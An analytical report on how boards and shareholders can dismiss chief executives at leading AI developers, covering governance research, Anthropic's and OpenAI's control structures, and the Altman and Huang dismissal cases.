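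The outcome depends on how much luck affects results. If luck moved results by only 1 point, shareholders would rightly want both executives fired, and their pressure would correct the board's reluctance to fire.

The two views imply different results at companies whose boards can resist shareholders. If this protection mainly shelters bad executives, performance should be worse than at other companies, both before a dismissal and under the executives whom boards keep. If it mainly helps boards discount bad luck, performance should be better in both cases. Under either view, performance should improve more after a dismissal than at other companies, so researchers cannot distinguish the views by the recovery that many earlier studies relied on.

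Fisman and colleagues tested this on 1,304 forced departures at large, mid-sized and some smaller US listed companies between 1994 and 2007. They measured a board's protection by counting how many defences against takeovers and shareholder pressure the company had, from a list of 24 that included staggered elections for directors. They measured performance by the change in return on assets compared with the industry.

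In the run-up to a dismissal, the change in return on assets was about 0.3 percentage points better at companies with 2.7 more defences (one standard deviation). Their recovery over the following two years was also more than 0.3 points larger. Among executives who kept their jobs despite a record that made dismissal likely, those at better-protected companies did slightly better afterwards, by about 0.14 points on the study's coefficients. The benefit was clearest for executives with five years or less in office. These results all fit the second view.

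The last result is fragile, though. Fisman and colleagues repeated the test with a shorter list of six defences that earlier work had tied most closely to poor company performance. Executives who kept their jobs generally did worse at companies with more of these defences. In the group at greatest risk, this disadvantage disappeared but did not become a notable advantage. On this measure, protected boards were no worse at deciding whom to spare, but there was little evidence that they were better.

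There are other reasons for caution. The list of 24 includes large severance payments, which may protect the executive more than the board. Fisman and colleagues read the list as a measure of weak shareholders partly because the results fit that reading, which is somewhat circular. They also counted nearly every departure before age 60 as forced, unless the executive died or went on to run another company in the database. Companies choose their own defences, so a steadier business might have both more of them and smaller falls in profit. Fisman and colleagues accept that such defences harm companies on average and claim a benefit only for decisions about dismissal.

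Luck plays a large part in whether a developer has a safety incident. If the argument is right, shareholders who judge by incidents would press boards to fire a good chief executive when a careful developer is unlucky, and to keep a bad one if a careless developer has so far been lucky.

Two ways of weakening shareholders therefore have quite different effects. Directors appointed by a trust or a non-profit can defy investors with few consequences, and they don't owe their seats to the chief executive. In the model, *S* is low and *C* is not high. A founder with most of the votes can remove the directors, so *C* is very high, and the founder, not the board, is free from other shareholders. Fisman and colleagues show that protection from shareholders helps most when *C* is low, so their findings support trust control much more than founder control.

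### Whether better information leads to more dismissals

Hermalin and Weisbach's disclosure model predicts that more precise reports lead to more dismissals. New reporting rules are a good way to test this because individual companies do not choose when the rules take effect. When a country adopts international accounting standards, for example, researchers can compare the change in dismissals at companies that had to switch with the change at companies elsewhere that did not. They still have to separate the effect of the new standards from that of any reform of company law or enforcement introduced at the same time.

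Gao and colleagues offer weaker evidence, because they compared companies whose accounts happened to differ in how informative they were. They treated volatile cash flow and large accruals (big gaps between reported profit and cash) as signs that profit was a noisy guide to long-term performance. CEO turnover followed performance less closely at companies with noisy accounts, as the learning model predicts.

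Companies with more informative accounts did not replace their chief executives more often overall. Companies with steadier cash flow replaced them less often, and this pattern was clearest among private companies. The study therefore doesn't support Hermalin and Weisbach's prediction about the number of dismissals. It doesn't refute them either, because volatile cash flow is also a sign of a troubled business, which may need a new chief executive for other reasons.

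The gap between listed and private companies also doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. About 90% of the private company-years came from annual reports filed with the US securities regulator, which requires companies with enough assets and shareholders to file them. Both groups therefore published audited accounts, and the gap remained after Gao and colleagues allowed for noise in those accounts. A developer that has never published accounts would reveal much more by listing than these private companies would have, so the study may understate how much a listing would change its board's behaviour.

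More disclosure could also make shareholders' pressure less misguided, because they would confuse luck with ability less often. But a stock market listing mainly improves investors' knowledge of a company's finances. They will learn each quarter what delays and safeguards cost, and much less about the harm these prevent, so their pressure on safety could become stronger without being better informed.

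### A founder who lists the company and keeps the votes

If a private, founder-led developer goes public, the founder's job security depends mainly on whether the founder keeps a majority of the votes or only a large minority.

If the founder holds a large minority of the votes, the study by Aran and colleagues is the best guide. Each year, 7.0% of chief executives at dual-class companies resigned or were replaced by their boards, compared with 7.6% at single-class companies, and poor results mattered about as much in both. The founder would therefore probably become more vulnerable to slow growth after the listing, particularly if short-term investors buy many of the shares. Safety work that delays revenue would then be riskier for the founder, although estimates for listed companies suggest that the added risk is small in any one year.

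A founder who holds a majority of the votes makes the developer a controlled company, as SpaceX became in June 2026 when it listed with Elon Musk holding more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. The board can still vote to dismiss the founder, but the founder can then replace the board. Statistical studies include too few such founders to estimate their risk of dismissal. The law and the few known cases suggest that it is close to zero unless the founder agrees to go, and takeover is not a threat to the founder either.

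Benchmarking can do little through the threat of dismissal when a founder holds a majority of the votes, because the founder may spend three times the peer norm on safety, or a third of it, and keep the job. Such a founder still has a financial stake in safety spending. Musk's economic share of SpaceX is about 42%, so an extra $1 billion of safety spending there would cost him roughly $420 million before tax. He would bear the same share of the company's losses from an accident, but not the harm to outsiders.

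A founder who steps down as chief executive but keeps a majority of the votes still decides who sits on the board. Unlike the founder, the successor can be fired. Whether the successor risks dismissal for doing more or less about safety than rivals depends largely on whether the founder approves.

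## Charters and filings: who can remove whom at the leading AI developers

Anthropic's seven founders together control a majority of the general shareholder votes, but those votes elect only three of the seven directors. A trust with no financial stake elects the other four, so the board can remove the chief executive against the founders' wishes.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Public investors can buy only one of the company's five classes of common stock, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes all five:

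- Class A, for public investors, has one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights but almost no votes. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no economic rights.
- Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It belongs to a company that the founders own, Founder LLC, and has no economic rights either.
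- Class E gives employees other than the founders a vote on a few specified matters.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. All three advised Anthropic on the design, so their account is not independent. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it, and Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

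Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, so Kevin Frazier, a law researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, wonders how independent they are. He calls relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over Anthropic's daily management and strategy. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it expects them to concentrate on extreme, long-range risks. For instance, by choosing the directors who judge the company's leaders, the trustees could make sure those leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

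The seven founders each have one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, need two more founders to agree with them. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. A yes-or-no vote among all seven cannot tie, but six founders could split evenly, and public investors would then decide the outcome, at least on a general shareholder matter.

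This arrangement was a late addition. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer who compared seven drafts of the filing found no founder share in the first, which left control with the trust alone. The founders' voting power has no fixed expiry date. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, it begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Class A holders would then fill the seats that the founders' votes now decide, and the trust would keep its own.

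KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would start serving staggered three-year terms at that point. Ordinary investors would still find it hard to replace the directors they elect, because they could remove one before the term ends only for cause.

Anthropic, which is listed on Nasdaq, is also a controlled company under the exchange's rules. This is because of the trust's power over the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Nasdaq does not require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and governance committee. Such committees usually recommend directors and oversee the board's evaluation of its own work, so she helps shape how the board monitors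 her brother. However, she cannot stop the trust from electing the directors it chooses.

### Counting the votes against Anthropic's chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to act through the directors it elects.

If all seven directors attend and Delaware's default rules apply, dismissal takes four votes. The trust's four directors can provide those votes if they are unanimous. If one of them does not support dismissal, the other three need a vote from a director whose seat the founders control.

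A vacancy among the trust's directors makes dismissal much harder. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors in early October 2026, before the company went public. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. With six directors present, dismissal would still have taken four votes, so the trust's three directors would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis. The other three could have prevented a vote by staying away, because three directors are not a quorum on a board with seven seats. If only Dario Amodei had stayed away, three votes out of five would have been enough.

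The charter in force at the time also gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. This made little difference to a motion to dismiss him, which would fail on a tie anyway, but it mattered more when he wanted something approved. With its fourth seat empty, the trust had no majority, so he could have carried a decision over the objections of all three of its directors if Razavi and his sister had backed him.

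If the trustees want a chief executive dismissed and the trust's directors refuse, the trustees can replace those directors and try again. The trust agreement is not public, so it is not known how many trustees must agree. If a simple majority of the five is enough, three people with no shares in Anthropic can replace most of its board. KSL reports that the company was expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it listed.

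If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director, because directors cannot remove one another and the founders' votes decide his seat. He might lose his say over the Class F share, since Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that only "continuing" founders vote on it. The remaining founders could still re-elect him, and he would then sit on the board that supervises his successor.

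### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

The trust's power depends on whether anyone can take it away, and accounts differ, partly because Anthropic has changed its charter several times. According to a Longterm Wiki entry that a language model checked, one way to change the trust's role under an earlier charter was a vote by holders of 85% of the voting power. In the version in force in early October 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required its consent and large majorities of several other share classes. The unpublished trust agreement, loops presumed, contained some other mechanism.

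After the filing in late October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The Class E shares fit this conclusion, since they let employees vote on a few matters and would have little purpose if the founders could act alone. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties.

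If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can act first, but a later vote may overrule it. A board can dismiss a chief executive in one meeting, while that vote would presumably take longer. Trustees who expected to lose the vote might avoid confronting the founders at all, and outsiders would then see no conflict.

The outcome of a safety dispute would depend heavily on the employees. Class E shares carry no economic rights, but staff at AI developers typically receive part of their pay in ordinary shares or options, so many of them would lose money if the dispute delayed a profitable model. Some also joined because of Anthropic's stated mission and might side with the trust. Pressure from OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023, even though they had no vote on the matter.

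It is also unclear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Stokel-Walker could not find a plain answer in the prospectus, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both as directors. The full board can forbid a release under its general authority over the business, whatever the committee's own powers. The four votes that could dismiss the chief executive could therefore also stop a release, if the directors learn of the danger in time.

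### OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Other shareholders have no board seats to fill, regardless of how much they have invested.

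A majority of the company's directors can dismiss Altman. If they won't, the foundation can replace them, much as Anthropic's trust can replace its four directors. But Anthropic's trustees and directors are different people, whereas many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Altman was on both boards when OpenAI restructured. For the foundation to remove directors for keeping a chief executive, those who sit on both boards and had supported that decision would have to change their minds.

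The law professor Ellen Aprill thinks the settlement gives the foundation stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left it mainly distributing grants. She also worries about people who sit on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself has a large financial interest in OpenAI, so if the company spent an extra $1 billion on safety, the foundation's share of the cost would be roughly $260 million before tax. Anthropic's trust would bear none of a similar cost at Anthropic because its stock carries no economic rights.

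Two of the foundation's directors are not directors of the company. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. They can raise concerns but are too few to outvote the foundation's other directors. As a condition of the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general had required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not be directors of the company.

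Delaware also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. This is stricter than the usual balancing duty in a public benefit corporation. Directors who follow the condition cannot fault a chief executive because a safety measure costs shareholders money. They could still object that spending more on safety than rivals do would harm the mission, for example by leaving a less careful developer in the lead.

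Before Altman or his delegate decides on a release, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee can then demand further measures, and it can halt the release even if the model meets the safety thresholds in OpenAI's published framework. The committee cannot use this power to order a release that management wants to hold back.

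Such a veto can make OpenAI more cautious than its chief executive would like, but it can't make the company less cautious. It also lets the foundation respond to weak safety practice much more mildly than by dismissing the chief executive, who may stay in the job for years even if the committee keeps stopping releases. Forced turnover would then be a poor measure of how strictly OpenAI's overseers treat safety, even if there were enough cases to count. How much the veto restrains management depends on whether the committee is willing to use it, and Stokel-Walker questions whether developers' oversight committees work in practice.

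### Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large developers have more familiar structures. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes, according to Webull, so he can elect and remove the whole board. He could also defeat a shareholder proposal for stricter model testing alone, even if it won 80% of the other votes, which would be only 32% of the total. Shareholders can still go to court. Legal 500 reports that a suit filed in Delaware in late October 2026 challenged a reorganisation of Meta's shares intended to preserve his control.

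Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement, its annual voting document for shareholders, the two together held slightly more than half of the votes, though neither had a majority alone. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds a tiny fraction of the votes, so his position depends on the board and, if they agree with each other, the founders.

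Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is a hired manager whom the board can dismiss without a founder's approval. The statistical studies of large listed companies therefore apply more directly to Microsoft than to the other developers.

At the other extreme, Elon Musk alone controls the board of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. He therefore limits how careful or careless a manager running xAI for him can be.

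| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release that management wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest | Four directors, if all seven attend | The board |
| OpenAI | The foundation elects all of them | A majority of the company's directors | The board, or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
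| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace it | The board, with the same limit |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board, if Page and Brin do not jointly oppose it | The board, with the same limit |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The board | The board |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, with over 80% of the votes | The board in law, but Musk can replace it | The board, with the same limit |

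Only OpenAI has a body outside the company's board with explicit power over releases. The other developers' boards would have to rely on their general authority, and a director who wanted to use it would first need to persuade colleagues that a release was a matter for the board.

### Pay tied to security

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large developer cutting its chief executive's pay over something close to safety practice. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for US government agencies. In 2024, federal reviewers called the company's security culture inadequate. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, then told a House committee that from July 2024, cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual performance element of senior executives' bonuses.

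Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year that had just ended, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to about $79 million, because most of it came in shares. The cut was equal to about 7% of that total.

This shows that a board can penalize an executive financially for weak security without firing anybody, though the penalty can be small next to share awards that reward growth. Nadella proposed the cut himself, so it is weak evidence of what the board would have imposed on an unwilling executive. The new bonus rule doesn't refer to rivals either, and a committee could judge each executive's cybersecurity performance against the company's own plans. The measure covers Microsoft's products and systems in general, so an executive could earn the full security bonus while releasing a model that gives dangerous advice,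 as long as nobody breaks into Microsoft's systems.

### How safety information reaches directors

Every power described so far depends on directors knowing what is happening inside the company, and they learn most of this from the executives they are judging. For example, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to management. A chief executive who plays down a bad test result in a report to the board may be the only person at the meeting who has seen the original result.

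Committees and observers depend less on management's account if they can question staff directly. Delaware's conditions gave Kolter the right to attend OpenAI's board meetings and receive the directors' papers, so the foundation does not have to rely on a summary from the company. At Anthropic, a committee of two, Narasimhan and Liddell, has to follow highly technical work, and neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan's industry is used to proving that a product is safe before selling it, which may help. Mowshowitz sees the trust, too, as serving good governance in general more than AI safety.

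Outside specialists could fill part of the gap. Anthropic has agreed to host embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside the company, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming this. The evaluators would help the board most if they reported to directors as well as to management.

Boards can also learn about problems from employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to run an internal channel through which staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks can report concerns anonymously. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for a chief executive to keep a complaint about their own conduct from the board. But a developer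 can finish testing a model and release it between two quarterly updates, and the law doesn't require the channel to be open to other employees.

People can also bypass management and write directly to the board, as three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed did in autumn 2026. Directors then have to decide between the writers' account and the company's, and both sides have an interest in how the dismissals look. If the board has its own technical advisers, it can check the safety claims separately from the employment dispute. Otherwise it has to ask the management that dismissed the writers.

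Comparisons with rivals can also mislead directors. They may see confidential reports about their own company's failed tests and near misses, but they usually know only what other developers choose to publish. If five developers are equally careless, each board could compare its own company's faults with four polished safety frameworks and conclude that its chief executive is below the norm. Management can also make itself look better by showing the board published safeguards on which the company matches its rivals and leaving out the work that nobody publishes.

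### Two views of founder control

Founders who want extra votes usually argue that investors are impatient. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Ordinary shares alone would have given him little say. Anthropic warns investors that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. A chief executive who did this at an ordinary listed company would run a somewhat higher risk of dismissal. Anthropic's shareholders cannot dismiss Amodei for it, because the founders and the trust between them decide every board seat.

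The opposing view is that the same votes protect founders from people who want more caution. Socially responsible investors, whose presence Lel linked to dismissals at polluting companies, have no more influence over Anthropic's board than impatient investors do. If the founders opposed a proposal for stronger safeguards, it would fail with 49.9% of the votes even if every share outside Class F backed it. According to UA.News, the filing warns that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

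Anyone making the first argument about Anthropic has to explain why the founders needed votes when the trust already elected most of the board. Under the first draft of the filing, outside shareholders could have chosen only a minority of directors, so they could not have replaced Amodei without support from directors the trust elected.

The founders' voting majority may protect Anthropic's trust from investors. If a large enough majority of shares can strip the trust of its powers, an investor could otherwise buy up shares, overrule the trustees, replace the managers with people who would spend less on safety, and sell at a profit. No outsider can assemble such a majority while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, provided that the Class F share counts in that decision. But if the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, the same arrangement weakens the trustees against the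 executives they are supposed to check. Whether it makes Anthropic safer depends on whether investors or executives are more likely to want less caution than the trust does.

Amodei's small stake is relevant to both views. His share of an extra $1 billion in safety spending would be only about $20 million before tax. With a stake that small, both caution and an accident would cost him far less money than they would cost Musk at SpaceX.

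Anthropic's founders have little to fear from shareholders if they delay a model, but they still decide how fast to move by looking at other developers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build the next ones. At Meta and SpaceX, where no trust or foundation can replace the directors, the founder's own view of the competition largely determines how cautious a chief executive can be.

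## Case reports: OpenAI in 2023, Nvidia in 2026, and Boeing

A charter can give directors enough votes to dismiss a chief executive, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will stay intact afterwards. OpenAI's board learned this in November 2023. Nvidia's board parted with its chief executive in November 2026 and took him back eleven days later. Boeing lost chief executives in 2019 and 2024 after safety failures, and neither returned.

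### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. It chose its own members, and investors had no vote. Three directors had left earlier that year, and six remained. They were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist), and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the outsiders could dismiss Altman if all four agreed.

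Much of what outsiders know about the preparations comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. Sutskever gave sworn testimony in the case in October 2025. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

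The four directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. In a public statement, they said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

The directors had told almost nobody beforehand. Toner later explained that they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard only shortly before the public did. Secrecy let the directors complete the vote, but it left them without allies among the staff or investors, and without a lasting successor.

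More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Microsoft made the threat credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the two men would lead a new research group there, and the letter said Microsoft had assured staff that there were jobs for all of them.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The buyers had little reason to pay that for a company whose staff were leaving. Nobody knows how many signed out of loyalty, for the money, or because their colleagues had. Sutskever also signed. He testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about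 it either.

The directors tried alternatives to reinstating Altman. They replaced Murati, their first interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever testified that they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return.

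Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman did not immediately regain his seat, and he accepted an outside review of what had happened.

### Whether safety was the reason

For the review, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without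 letting Altman answer their concerns. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary appeared.

OpenAI has never published the full report. WilmerHale worked for a committee of Taylor and Summers, who joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. However, Shear, whom the old board itself had chosen as chief executive, had already denied that the board removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

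The former directors gave safety more weight. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly tell how well they worked. She also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In an essay for *The Economist* the same month, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance at AI companies cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, relying on WilmerHale's finding.

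Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) gives examples of the alleged inaccuracies. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that reviewed the safety of new models and features before release. Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, it turned out that the board had approved only one. Altman later told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the joint board to review another model, but when she asked the company's top lawyer, he didn't recall saying so.

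These accounts fit a narrow reading of the review. The directors claimed that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, including what he told them about safety reviews. They did not claim that a particular model was too dangerous to release, or that OpenAI tested less than its rivals. A board that depends on its chief executive for safety information can't supervise safety practice, good or bad, if it thinks he is misleading it. On the evidence so far, safety was one subject of the quarrel over honesty and probably not a separate ground for dismissal, though many people assumed at the time that it was.

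The case contains one comparison of developers' safety practice, made by a director. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how companies and governments can credibly signal their intentions. It contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. Altman objected that criticism from a director would harm OpenAI while US regulators were investigating it. Toner says he then misled other directors to have her removed. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove her but had not tried to manipulate the board.

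An unfavourable comparison helped turn a chief executive against the director who published it, but there is no sign that it made him change the company's safety practice.

The new board adopted stronger rules on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for whistleblowers. In May 2024 it formed the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt releases. Altman was a member until that September. Also in May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control very capable AI systems, left the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI might have changed in the same way even without the failed dismissal, since ChatGPT's success had already made it far more commercial.

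### Huang's eleven days out of office

Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI developers train their models, but it isn't an AI developer itself, and its board wasn't judging how safely anyone built a model. The case is useful because shareholders and directors could, on paper, easily remove a celebrated founder. Jensen Huang held about 3.61% of the shares, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid deepening scandal*. Jenter and Kanaan found that chief executives were much safer from dismissal when they held more than 5%.

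Poor results were not the problem either. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* reports that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was a record $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year.

Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry on 8 November, after press reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The reports concerned his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore that US authorities suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Mathur writes in *Why Nvidia's board is investigating CEO Jensen Huang* that the directors said they had no reason to believe national security or Nvidia's secrets were compromised, and that Huang would cooperate. They also expressed confidence in him. China denied the allegations, and no public evidence has established that Huang knowingly helped its intelligence services.

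Three days later, on 11 November, the directors met to consider removing him, a person familiar with the matter told CNA. Another report that day was about a relationship with an executive who reported to him. The board accepted his resignation immediately and appointed Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, as interim chief executive. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) points out that neither the press release nor the regulatory filing gave a reason.

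On 17 November, Harvey Jones, the new chair, told investors why Huang had left. He said Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Jones added that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, who had publicly apologised and offered to return a few hours earlier. If the directors had indeed met to consider removing Huang, his departure was probably forced turnover, despite the word "voluntarily".

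By then the directors were under pressure from several sides. Observer reports that an open letter supporting Huang eventually drew more than 200,000 signatures, including about 10,000 from people the organisers identified as Nvidia employees. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025, so even if all the employee signatures were genuine, fewer than three in ten of its staff had signed, compared with more than nine in ten at OpenAI.

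Some investors also objected. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owns Nvidia shares, warning against a "rush to judgment" before anyone knew what had happened. He also opposed political pressure from either side.

The share price created pressure in the same direction. On 12 November the shares opened 13% lower and then recovered to about 7% below the previous close. Equibles, a site that collects company filings, lists 24.1 billion shares, so a 7% fall removed about $300 billion of market value, far more than Taylor's estimate of the typical cost of a replacement.

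President Donald Trump first suggested Apple's Tim Cook as a successor, but by 16 November he was telling reporters he would not mind seeing Huang back. Huang later testified that he spoke with Trump twice while out of office. He also said Vice President JD Vance had offered the directors access to the administration, which was willing to give assurances about national security, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test*.

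On 22 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as chief executive and director. Nvidia announced the next day that discussions with him had satisfied the directors about his "candor and ability to lead". Input from senior levels of the US government had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. The inquiry would continue.

Trump claimed a larger role. He told CNBC "I convinced them", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026) quotes him as saying the board did "what we wanted them to do". Politicians like to take credit, and the directors had other reasons to reverse themselves. But they reinstated Huang five days after ruling that out, before their own investigators had finished, and the only new information they cited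 came from Huang and the government.

Trump also had money in Nvidia. Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn’t Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested* cites *The Washington Post*, which put his holdings at between $13 million and $62 million at the end of August. The White House says he does not manage his own investments.

The shares rose by about a third in early trading on 23 November, much more than they had lost on the morning after the resignation. Either they had fallen further in between, or investors were welcoming the government's support as well as Huang.

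### What followed at Nvidia

The board had created a committee of independent directors on 17 November to oversee export controls and national security. When it reinstated Huang, it also promised a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. A week later Nvidia changed the plan so that this officer would report to Huang and the board. The chief security officer and a new head of global intelligence and national security would report to Huang.

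In The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*, the adviser Adrian Balfour says it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both the CEO and the board. In his view, what matters is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia had not made that clear, and Huang was still under investigation. AI developers face the same problem when the executive who wants to release a model controls the careers of the people who assess its safety.

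On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee that he had not disclosed the relationship with the former Megaspeed executive to the board. The committee's chairman said he was willing to subpoena the directors, according to AP's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls but accepted that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China.

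The next day, Nvidia told regulators that it could not file its quarterly report on time because it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls. Senior managers had not reported their relationships as company policy required and had failed to set the right tone. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, writes that the inquiry had also widened and now covered Huang's relationships with employees, the conduct of a former head of sales and possible breaches of export controls. Nvidia said that its past accounts contained no misstatements.

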